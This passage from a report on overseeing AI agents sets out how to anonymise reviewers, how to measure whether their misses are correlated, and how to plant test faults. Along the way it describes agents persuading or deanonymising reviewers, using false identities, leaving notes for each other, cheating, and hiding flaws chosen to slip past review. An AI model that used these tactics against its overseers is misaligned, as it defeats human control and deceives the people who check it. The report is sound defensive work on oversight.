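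All these results concern chatbots and their users. An agent explaining its work to a reviewer is in a somewhat different position, but the engineer's question about duplicate alerts invites the same easy agreement.

### Five measures and what they leak

A company can limit what an agent knows about its reviewers in five ways. Each still leaks something.

| Measure | What it removes | What still leaks |
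|---|---|---|
| A relay that passes on reviewers' messages under pseudonyms | Names and job titles; with a new pseudonym each time, also the obvious link between reviews | Writing style, expertise and time of reply |
| A standard question form | Personal wording, leading questions and live conversation | Follow-up questions, especially ones that only one specialist would ask |
| Clearing the agent's memory between reviews | Its notes on earlier exchanges | Code history, old tickets, other agents' notes and anything the model learned in training |
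| Keeping individual verdicts out of training data | The chance to learn one person's blind spots from that person's approvals | What reviewers approve on average, if the company trains on pooled verdicts |
| Blocking contact outside the review channel | Direct lobbying, and lookups in the staff directory | Messages that employees pass on, and anything the model already knows about a reviewer |

The relay could be the case manager who already controls when reviewers see the agent's account, or a program that the agent cannot change. A permanent pseudonym such as "Reviewer 7" is not enough, because the agent could still build a record of Reviewer 7's decisions. The relay should also send replies at fixed times, since the agent could otherwise recognise reviewers by when they usually answer.

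A standard form has the same questions for every proposal. It might require the agent to list every kind of command that will no longer trigger an alert from the monitor, rather than just say whether the change only removes duplicates. If the specialist's questions are always on the form, the agent can't tell from them that a specialist is reading the answers.

Replacing a conversation with a form may be more useful than hiding who is asking. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a 200-word persuasive message and found that conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. By those figures, replacing the conversation with a short written statement would reduce persuasion by roughly 30%, far more than withholding personal data did in the same research. Length may explain part of the difference, since the conversations lasted nine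 minutes on average and gave the AI room for more arguments.

When a company clears an agent's memory, it can keep the technical lessons in a file that records past objections but not who made them. It must also stop agents from leaving notes for each other, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in, because clearing one agent's memory does not erase what it has told the others. The reviewer will also still remember what the agent said, and its effect can last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

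In training, the company could base the agent's reward on results it has verified, such as whether the new monitor still catches every command on a fixed list, and not on whether anyone approved the change. This also makes the agent less likely to learn what pleases reviewers on average, though it could still exploit gaps in the list.

The false identities in the AISI incident show why a company should block an agent's outside contact. The company can cut off the agent's email, chat and outside accounts, but a product manager who wants the change may still forward the agent's arguments to the specialist reviewing it. Reviewers should report any contact about an open proposal, even from a colleague.

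### Recognising a reviewer from their writing

Language models can now identify people from text that doesn't name them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and a set of pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent identified users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interview project with high precision, matching what a dedicated human investigator would need hours to do.

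*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether language models could identify who wrote an anonymised scientific text from a set of closely related candidates. The models identified the right person 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

A company's reviewers may be easier to identify than strangers online, because an agent might have only ten people to choose from and years of their code comments to compare. But review comments are often short, and neither study covered people who review AI agents.

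Imperfect anonymity can still help a lot. In the earlier example, a harmful change got past all three reviewers 21.6% of the time when the agent gave each one a suitable argument. Suppose the agent must instead guess who each reviewer is, guesses right 42% of the time, and gives an unsuitable argument whenever it is wrong. Each reviewer then misses 31% of these changes, and about 3% get past all three. This assumes the guesses are independent and the agent cannot give every reviewer all the arguments.

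The relay can also disguise the reviewer's writing style. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used an AI agent to identify the features of a news article that pointed to its author, and then to guide a rewrite. The rewritten text was harder to attribute but kept its meaning. A company that tries this should let the reviewer approve the new version, because a small change in wording can weaken an objection. It should also do the rewriting with a different model from the agent's. Even after rewriting, the subject of a comment may identify the reviewer, for example if only one person in the company understands a certain kind of memory error.

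### How much anonymity is worth

The experiments suggest that an AI persuades mostly through what it says, not by tailoring it to the listener. In Hackenburg and colleagues' results, about 95% of the effect remained without personal data. Even in the stock-ranking experiment, the best evidence that tailoring works, the number of people who changed their ranking without tailoring was well over half the number who did with it. Hiding reviewers' identities therefore removes only part of the risk, probably the smaller part.

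A company should first have someone judge the raw evidence before reading the agent's account. It should then limit the account to a few claims, each with evidence a reviewer can check, and send everyone the same text. This keeps the agent from telling the engineer one thing and the manager another, and from winning people over with the sheer amount of information. Taking names off forms, clearing memory and keeping individual verdicts out of training are also worthwhile because they take fairly little effort. Rewriting every comment takes more, so a company might reserve it for the most important decisions.

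Reviewer anonymity matters more when the same few people review an agent for a long time, since the agent then has many chances to learn their habits. It also matters more for decisions with no single right answer, such as whether the remaining risk justifies delaying a release.

Hiding the reviewer's identity also has a drawback, because an agent that doesn't know who will read its explanation can't adjust it for a manager who doesn't read code. The company could ask the agent for a technical version and a plain one, and give both to every reviewer. A reviewer who reads both can notice if the plain version leaves out a risk that the technical one mentions.

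### Names that only the organisation can see

A company can hide reviewers' names from the agent while keeping its own record of who approved each change. Without that record, nobody could be asked to explain an approval, a careless reviewer could hide behind a pseudonym, and investigators could not find out whether the same person had approved three harmful changes in a row.

Each reviewer would sign in under their real name to a system that the agent cannot read. The system would store the reviewer's name, decision and reasons, along with the time, and give the agent only the decision and any technical objections. The case manager would need the names to assign work, and auditors and incident investigators could look them up when necessary. The system should record who looks up a name, so that a manager who wants a release cannot secretly find out who is blocking it.

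Ordinary software tools can undermine this arrangement. Many code repositories show the approver's name next to each change, and an agent working on the code can usually read that history. The company could have the repository show only that the review group approved the change and keep individual signatures in the separate system. It should also check old entries, because several years of named approvals would give the agent the record that the pseudonyms are meant to hide.

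## Measuring whether reviewers are independent

A private record of who approved what also lets a company check whether its reviewers miss the same items. Without that check, the company has to guess how independent they are, using indirect signs such as who reports to whom or how often two reviewers agree.

An organisation chart shows who could put pressure on a reviewer, but neither the chart nor the vendor's name on an AI tool shows what a reviewer overlooks. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), one AI model wrote software and other AI checkers tested it, and researchers counted how many of 46 planted faults the tests caught. A checker that used the builder's model, but started without the builder's earlier context, did better than the builder's own tests on 11 faults and worse on one. A checker from another provider, which would look more independent judging by the vendor's name, did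 worse than the same-model checker on 13 faults and better on none, perhaps because it was a weaker tester.

### Agreement and kappa

Reviewers can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistakes. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects the agreement rate for how often two reviewers would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. It is 0 if they agree exactly that often and 1 if they always agree. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa distinguishes shared mistakes from shared correct answers.

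The table below uses invented reviewers and assumes that 5% of items are harmful.

| Pair of reviewers | Agreement | Kappa | Harmful items that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 10% and raises false alarms on 5%; all errors independent | 90.1% | 0.41 | 1% |
| The same error rates, but both miss exactly the same harmful items | 91.0% | 0.46 | 10% |
| Each misses 1% and raises false alarms on 1%; all errors independent | 98.0% | 0.82 | 0.01% |

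When two reviewers miss all the same harmful items, their agreement and kappa barely change, because most of the verdicts concern safe items, but ten times as many harmful items get past both of them. The highly skilled pair has by far the highest kappa even though their errors are independent. A company would therefore break up its best pair if it treated a high kappa as a warning sign, and could keep a pair that misses the same items if it treated a high kappa as reassurance.

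### The coincident-failure ratio

A better measure is the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate of joint misses divided by the rate expected if the checkers were independent. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence. A higher ratio means that the checkers miss the same problems more often than expected, and a lower one means that each tends to catch what the other misses.

Ghanem defines the ratio for a builder and a checker:

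ratio = share of the builder's outputs that are flawed and pass the checker / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources)

Suppose an agent puts a flaw in 8% of its changes, and a checker misses 10% of the flaws that other people have planted. If the checker is independent of the agent, 0.8% of the agent's changes should be flawed and get through. If 2% do, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 2.5, because the checker misses 25% of the agent's flaws rather than 10%.

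This does not prove that the agent and the checker share a blind spot, since the agent's flaws may be harder for anyone to find. To test this, the company could give both sets of flaws to an unrelated checker. If that checker's ratio is also about 2.5, the agent's flaws are probably just harder to find. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of flaw, because a checker may be independent of a builder on memory errors but not on errors in access rules. He would also repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

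The calculation needs some faults that the builder made itself. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the builder model produced no faulty programs, so the only faults to analyse were planted ones.

For two human reviewers, the company gives both of them the same planted faults:

ratio = share of faults that both miss / (first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate)

Suppose a company plants 200 faults and each reviewer misses 20 of them, or 10%. If their misses are independent, they should share about two misses (200 × 10% × 10%). If they share eight, the ratio of actual to expected shared misses is 4. Independent reviewers would share eight or more misses only about once in 900 such tests. If we treat the two miss rates as known, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 7.9, so the company can be fairly confident that the misses are correlated, but not about how strongly.

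Each fault must go to both reviewers, even if one has already blocked it. If the second reviewer received only the 20 faults that the first had missed, the company would see the second miss eight, or 40%. It could not tell whether the second reviewer was generally poor, or missed only one fault in ten overall but tended to miss the same ones as the first.

The highest possible ratio also depends on the miss rates. It is 10 for two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful items, and 100 for two who each miss 1%. A pair with a ratio of 20 and miss rates of 1% would let through 0.2% of harmful items, far fewer than the 4% in the example above. A company should therefore always report the joint miss rate next to the ratio.

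Knight and Leveson's ratio of about ten is based on cases where at least two of their 27 programs failed, so it isn't directly comparable to a ratio for two reviewers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

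### Rare and severe faults

Suppose ten of the 200 planted faults are severe, such as changes that switch the monitor off, and at least one reviewer catches each of them. This result is weak evidence of independence. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of severe faults, and always miss the same ones, would still have a 35% chance of no joint miss among ten.

Good reviewers make the problem harder, because they produce so few joint misses to count.

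| Each reviewer's miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Planted faults needed to expect two joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 200 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 800 |
| 2% | 0.04% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 20,000 |

Detecting strong correlation would take fewer faults than this, but ruling out moderate correlation takes many. Most companies could not write 5,000 convincing severe faults. They could use milder faults of the same kind, but two reviewers who are independent on mild faults may not be independent on severe ones.

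The company can do fewer reviews by reusing only the faults that somebody has missed, since only those can become joint misses. If the first reviewer misses 20 faults, the company can send them to several other reviewers, who judge them blind, and compare their miss rate on these faults with their usual rate. This quickly shows whether the faults are hard for everyone, but 20 faults judged by five people provide less information than 100 different faults.

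### Planting faults among real work

A seeded-fault programme is only useful if the reviewers treat the planted items like any others. Forensic laboratories have faced this problem for decades, because accredited ones must regularly test their analysts, who usually know when they are being tested. In a 1977 study of US laboratories, false positives and false negatives were both more frequent on samples that looked like routine work than on declared tests.

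The Houston Forensic Science Center began planting test cases among its real ones in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program. A quality division prepares most of the test cases. It is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management. For a drink-driving case, the staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, put it in an ordinary police kit, and invent a suspect with a name, an address and a driving licence number. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells each officer afterwards, so that the officer is prepared if an analyst calls with a question.

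By 2018 the laboratory aimed to make planted cases about 5% of its monthly work. From September 2015 to the end of 2018 it submitted 973 planted cases and completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 of the completed cases (about 6%) as tests. In the drugs section, they recognised 11%.

Small details revealed which cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the staff began writing with their other hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical results, so supervisors stopped assigning such cases to neighbours. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly identified a gun as a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

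The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a planted case and explains how they spotted it, and charges one dollar for a wrong guess. The scheme helped staff fix the leaks but also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A company could let reviewers privately report a suspected test after recording a verdict, then calculate the miss rate with and without the suspected tests.

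For the monitor, a red team that does not answer to the agent's developers could write the faults. It might take a sound proposal from the agent, add a flaw and leave the agent's summary unchanged. The altered proposal should pass the same automated tests as real proposals, or it will be easier to catch than what reviewers normally see. It should enter the queue through the same software, at an ordinary time and in the agent's usual style. Ghanem adds matched items without flaws, so the company can measure false alarms too. He also warns that an adversary who learns the test set can optimise against it, so the company should keep the set secret, including from the agent, and replace it regularly.

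At Houston's rate of 5%, a company that reviews 1,000 proposals a month could plant 50 faults a month and reach 200 in four months. With 100 proposals a month, reaching 200 would take more than three years, and the developer would probably have replaced the agent's model several times by then. Smaller companies may need a higher rate or shared test sets.

Even if every reviewer approves a planted fault, it must never run. Houston makes its DNA test cases from staff volunteers' saliva or purchased body fluids, and keeps the resulting profiles in an internal database so that analysts do not enter them in the national one. A company could similarly keep a list of planted proposals that neither the reviewers nor the agent can read, and have its release system refuse any proposal on it. If reviewers judge at different times, they should learn that a proposal contained a planted fault only after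 all of them have recorded a verdict.

### What counts as a miss

Houston's perfect score depends partly on how the laboratory defined a satisfactory result. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases in which examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they answered "inconclusive" in 31% of comparisons where the gun was the same and in 74% of those where the guns were different. The laboratory accepted these answers because some items were in poor condition and staff had deliberately made others difficult.

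A company needs a similar rule before its programme starts. If a reviewer asks for more information about a planted fault, the fault should count as caught only if the proposal would have stayed blocked until somebody answered. Otherwise, reviewers could earn a perfect score by asking vague questions about every proposal.

The firearms results also don't show whether the examiners' errors were independent, because two examiners had agreed on each conclusion. A laboratory that records only the joint answer cannot calculate a coincident-failure ratio. Houston also completed 40 blind verifications of firearms evidence. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of them and settled every disagreement by discussion. A company would need to keep its reviewers' original verdicts from before any such discussion.

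Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. One Houston analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Someone should therefore confirm that each planted fault works as intended before anyone blames a reviewer for missing it.

### Test images in airport baggage

Airports plant faults on a much larger scale. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags. This gives screeners practice and feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are so rare. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners who miss too many of these images.

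Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of the fake threat images projected into X-ray scans of baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to judge 600 such images from an airport where the hit rate was 88%. The screeners rated 34% as unrealistic, either because the item looked wrongly placed or because they thought no terrorist would put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They rated 65% of the images of loose items in a tray as unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

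Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would catch. It is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the projected images also do well on a separate certification test. The difference between trays and bags suggests that a fault planted in software will probably look less artificial in a change of ordinary size and complexity than in a change of only three lines.

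Unrealistic tests can also distort the coincident-failure ratio. Suppose a third of the planted faults look artificial and every reviewer catches them, while two reviewers each independently miss 15% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, and both miss 1.5%, so the ratio is 1.5 even though their misses on realistic faults are independent. The company would overestimate the correlation between the reviewers, and it would also underestimate the share of realistic faults that get past both, which is 2.25% rather than 1.5%.

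Planting faults also changes how people work. People searching for targets miss more of them when they are rare, and planting faults makes faults less rare. A miss rate measured while the company plants faults may therefore not hold if it stops.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture–recapture uses real flaws instead of planted ones. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. In software inspection, two reviewers search separately, and a flaw that both find counts as recaptured.

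Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a program and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first had found. If the second also found half of all the flaws, the 15 must be half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The reviewers have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some flaws are easy for everyone, the reviewers' lists overlap more, and the estimate is too low. If the program really had 40 flaws, 15 would remain, three times the estimate, even though the coincident-failure ratio would be only 1.2. A fairly small correlation can therefore cause the estimate to miss most of the remaining flaws. Nobody can detect the error from the lists alone, because two independent reviewers of a program with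 30 flaws could produce the same lists.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested capture-recapture with software professionals at NASA, who reviewed requirements documents whose defects the researchers already knew. The estimates were mostly too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With four or five, the versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had typical errors of 5% to 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates, and proposed correcting them with a factor based on past experience.

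A company with two or three reviewers should treat the estimate of remaining flaws as a rough minimum. If the estimate is 20, the company has good reason to do another review, but it shouldn't skip one just because the estimate is zero.

### Varying who sees the AI's report

A company can also test whether a particular practice makes its reviewers' errors more alike. Gans proposes that journals randomly give an AI assessment to both reviewers of a manuscript, to one or to neither, and then compare how much the reviewers disagree across the three groups. The journal does not need to know how good the manuscripts are for this.

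If two reviewers score the same manuscript, its true quality affects both scores equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. When their errors are unrelated, the variance of that difference is the sum of their two error variances.

| Who receives the AI report | Variance of the difference between scores | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 2.0 | Without the report, each reviewer's error variance is 1.0 |
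| One reviewer | 1.5 | With the report, it falls to 0.5 |
| Both reviewers | 0.5 | It would be 1.0 if their errors were unrelated, so the error correlation is 0.5 |

The report makes each reviewer more accurate, but half of the remaining error variance is now common to both. With these figures, their average score is no more accurate when both have the report than when only one does.

An error that both reviewers would make anyway also cancels out, so the comparison detects only the similarity that the report adds, not blind spots the reviewers already shared. It is also less informative about approvals and objections than about scores. If two reviewers disagree less after reading the agent's summary, they may both be catching more flaws or both be missing more. The company can find out which by planting faults, because it then knows the right answer.

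Ghanem hypothesises that a person's coincident-failure ratio with a machine builder is higher when the person sees the machine's verdict before recording a judgement rather than after. Finding no measurable difference would refute this, but nobody has tested it directly. Ghanem cites indirect support from Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to judge first.

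A company could run the test by choosing the order at random for each review. If reviewers miss 20% of the flaws in an agent's work when they judge first and 30% when they see its verdict first, the company would need about 290 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies will know of 580 flaws in one agent's work, so several reviewers would probably have to judge each flaw.

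The company should look at the miss rates as well as the ratio. If the machine's verdict helped reviewers catch more flaws from other sources but left their misses on its own flaws unchanged, the ratio would rise even though the reviewers had improved. If the verdict made them miss more flaws of both kinds in the same proportion, the ratio would stay the same even though they had become worse.

### Faults that a deceptive AI might write

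The most serious objection to planted faults is that they may not resemble those a deceptive AI would produce. Software testing has a milder form of this problem. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting faults in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones remained. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others later argued that the method was inaccurate because planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. A deceptive AI would widen this gap in difficulty by choosing flaws it expects its reviewers to miss.

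More realistic planted flaws reduce the problem. A company can include flaws that real agents have produced, and can give its red team the reviewers' past verdicts and ask it to exploit the reviewers' habits. It can also have a model hide flaws on purpose, as in auditing games. It could then show a mixture of planted and genuine flaws to people who did not write them. If they can tell the two apart, the planted flaws are not yet realistic enough.

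Unrealistic planted faults distort comparisons between review conditions less than they distort the measured miss rates themselves. If reviewers catch more of the same planted faults when they work blind, the company has some reason to prefer blind review, even if the true miss rates are higher than the measured ones in both conditions. The comparison would still mislead if blinding helped reviewers catch ordinary faults but not deliberately hidden ones.

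The company should calculate the joint miss rate separately for the hardest faults. In the earlier example, both reviewers missed eight of 200 faults, or 4%. Suppose all eight were among 20 that the red team had designed to get past these two people. The joint miss rate on those 20 would be 40%, which is a better guide than the average to what a deceptive agent could achieve. Even 40% may be too low if the agent is better at hiding flaws than the red team.

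## What separation costs and when added checks weaken oversight

A company can plant faults to measure how much protection it gets from a second reviewer, then weigh that protection against the drawbacks, which are mostly staff time and delay.

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 changes a month, each review takes 30 minutes, and a reviewer opens a proposal four working hours after it arrives. Given the error rates in the earlier table on blocking rules, two people reviewing in parallel disagree on 99 of the changes. These figures are all invented. The last row of the table below uses a measured range from Berger and colleagues, whose separated design needed a human tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

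| Design | Review hours per month | Time to a decision if nobody disagrees | Changes that need another person and take 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 500 | 4.5 hours | None |
| Two in parallel, with arbitration | 1,050 | 4.5 hours | 10% |
| One reviewer and an AI checker, with a human tiebreaker | 610 to 745 | 4.5 hours | 22% to 49% |

If one person can do 80 hours of careful review a month, the company needs seven reviewers for the first design and 14 for the second. Parallel review doubles the work but adds little delay. If the second reviewer waited for the first to finish, every change the first approved would take nine hours.

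The design with a tiebreaker appears to save a lot of reviewer time, but it needs an AI checker separate from the agent that proposed the change, since an agent should have no vote on its own work. The saving shrinks if the tiebreaker needs longer than the first reviewer. At an hour per tie, the total rises to between 720 and 990 hours. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this job to scarce senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. In this example, a senior specialist would have 220 to 490 ties each month, compared with 99 if the disputes were between two human reviewers.

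The extra hours of review catch more harmful changes when the reviewers' errors are less alike. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes are harmful and either reviewer can block a change. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 4.5 more harmful changes in 500 hours, or one for every 110 hours. With the earlier mix of easy and hard items, the second reviewer catches only 1.6 more, or one for every 310 hours or so. Giving the second reviewer the activity logs reduces this to about 130 hours per harmful change caught, or 270 if reading the logs doubles the time per review. Giving the second reviewer different evidence is therefore worthwhile even when it makes each review slower.

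### Working less hard when somebody else will check

The calculation assumes that people review as carefully in pairs as they do alone. Social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, can cancel the whole benefit of a second check.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek had people supervise an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who worked with a partner and expected only the pair's joint result to be assessed checked the system less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

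A loss of that size would eliminate the benefit in the example. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful changes when working alone would catch 67.5% after becoming a quarter less effective. Two such reviewers, with fully independent errors, would together miss 10.6% of harmful changes, slightly more than the 10% missed by one careful reviewer working alone.

Later experiments suggest the loss is avoidable. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked 60 people to search images resembling mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. Some worked alone. Others believed a partner was inspecting the same images before or after them, though neither would see the other's marks and only their joint result would count. Those who believed they had a partner searched as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. Pairs found 70.9% of the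 targets and individuals 39.8%, but pairs also raised more false alarms. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large loss of effort.

It is unclear why people loafed in one experiment and not in the other. The 2018 participants watched a system at the same time as their partners, as two employees might watch one screen of alerts. The 2024 participants had to finish each set of images themselves, which is closer to reviewing a proposal. For a company, loafing is therefore a greater concern in shared monitoring than in blind reviews of individual changes.

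In Cymek's second experiment, people inspected images already marked by a fictitious, very reliable first inspector. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while people who inspected first spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, so seeing the marks did not clearly reduce effort compared with working alone. In earlier research by Cymek and a colleague, people who also had other tasks checked substantially less after seeing a reliable partner's results. Reviewers who fit approvals in between other work are probably closer to that situation.

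Effort can also fall without showing in the records. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked nearly all the defects correctly. The robot then missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and those checking after the robot found 3.3, so they missed about twice as many. Both groups took their time and uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards. A company that logs how long the security specialist had a file open will not notice this kind of inattention. Planted faults can reveal it, and they also provide the individual feedback that prevented loafing in the 2018 study.

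### More guards and less security

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against adding checks. He questioned the rush to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 and gave three reasons why more guards could mean less security. Each reason has a counterpart in the review of AI agents.

- **Common errors.** An added component can fail in a way that disables the rest. A new guard might help thieves from the inside. Similarly, a new reviewer or AI checker needs access to code, logs and verdicts, and an agent that gained control of that access could use it against the other checks.
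- **Shirking.** Each guard may leave the work to the others, as in the 2018 experiment.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel well protected may take more risks. Developers may test less because two reviewers will look at the change anyway.

Even moderate overcompensation can do damage. With the mix of easy and hard items, adding a second blind reviewer reduces the harmful changes that get through from 5 a month to 3.4. If developers then test less, and the number of harmful proposals rises from 50 to 75, about 5.1 get through, and the company has spent 500 hours without any reduction.

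Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common errors. A simulation can show that the effect is possible under certain assumptions, but not how often it occurs. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that Sagan's arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

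Bunn's reply fits Cymek's results, in which pairs usually beat individuals despite some loss of effort. The company should therefore count the harmful proposals that developers submit, as well as those that reviewers miss, before and after adding a reviewer, since overcompensation appears only in the number submitted.

### Hiding the second reviewer

Keeping a second check secret so that reviewers don't work less hard would probably help only a little. Participants in Cymek's blind experiment knew that a partner would inspect the same images, and they showed no sign of loafing. Where people did loaf, individual feedback solved the problem without deceiving anyone.

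A company also treats its reviewers badly if it hides from them that others review the same changes. A specialist who believes that only she can stop an agent from causing a disaster carries an exaggerated burden and cannot judge how much responsibility she is accepting. She would probably learn the truth soon, because the first dispute that went to arbitration would reveal the other reviewer, and she would then have reason to doubt the company's other statements about safety. Until then, she would not know whom to warn if she saw something dangerous.

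A better arrangement is to tell everyone how the system works and hide only which cases it applies to, as in a seeded-fault programme. The company could announce that a random fifth of routine changes get a second blind review. Each reviewer would then know that nobody else might check their work. In the example this takes 100 hours a month, a fifth of the time needed for a second review of everything.

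### What discussion adds

Blind review also stops reviewers from correcting each other's mistakes, because they cannot talk to each other. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this matters.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. Participants answered over five rounds. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and some saw none. Seeing other answers made people's estimates more alike without making the group more accurate.

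These participants saw numbers but could not ask anyone for reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, let people talk. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down estimates of quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. People could also revise their own estimates afterwards. Revising hardly improved their estimates on questions they had not discussed, so the improvement did not come from having a second try.

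In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, one group's answer was no better than the average of five separate answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten. Discussion helped only when the researchers combined answers from several groups that had not spoken to each other. It made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so averaging across groups cancelled more of the error. A company with one panel of three reviewers has a single group, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the panel's joint answer to beat three separate ones. Errors in approvals also cannot be averaged out as errors in estimates can.

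Other work suggests that the two experiments conflict partly because their conditions differed. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, found the result from Lorenz and colleagues surprising and pointed to earlier research in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made people more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helped depended on how the first estimates were distributed and how much a few people dominated the network.

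The experiment closest to AI oversight found no benefit from discussion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) had people read a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite claims about an unfamiliar technology. In the groups that later talked, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, although chance could explain that gain. After they discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 62.2%. When the researchers combined people's separate answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. They also tested panels of AI judges, and those that had to reach a consensus became less accurate, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. People may behave differently, but the drop is a reason not to require reviewers to agree.

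### Judge first, talk afterwards

The participants in Buenos Aires had written down their own answers before they talked. Delphi methods, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s to collect expert opinion, also begin with separate answers. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. They may repeat this several times without meeting.

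For the change to the monitor, the engineer and the specialist would each record a verdict, the evidence behind it and any smaller doubts. The case manager would send each of them the other's evidence and doubts, but not the name or verdict. Leaving out the verdict keeps attention on the evidence. The specialist might learn that one test covers only the old file, check whether that matters, and record a second verdict. If the two still disagreed, they would meet.

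A reviewer could change an approval to an objection at any time. To withdraw an objection, the reviewer would have to write down the evidence showing that the suspected harm could not happen. The company would calculate the coincident-failure ratio from the first verdicts.

If two reviewers and the case manager spend 15 minutes discussing each change, covering all 1,000 changes takes 750 person-hours, while covering only the 99 disputed ones takes about 74. But discussing only disputes leaves out changes that both reviewers wrongly approved, so reviewers should record their doubts even when they approve.

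### When each reviewer holds part of a warning

Separation is most dangerous when the evidence is spread among several people. The engineer may notice that the agent edited a test it didn't need to change. The specialist may see an unfamiliar account in the logs, and the manager may remember that the agent asked twice for a faster decision. Each oddity alone has an innocent explanation, so all three might approve.

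Suppose each oddity accompanies 10% of safe changes and 40% of harmful ones, independently of the others, and that one change in twenty is harmful. Someone who knows of one oddity should put the chance of harm at 17%, while someone who knows of all three should put it at 77%. These figures are invented, but they show why somebody has to read the reviewers' doubts together. The case manager can do this on the day the reviewers record them, and stop any change with two or more doubts against it.

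Even that may be too slow. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents took less than four hours to develop a general way of cheating, about as long as a proposal waits for a reviewer in the example above. Reviewers therefore need a way to raise an alarm that does not depend on the normal order of work:

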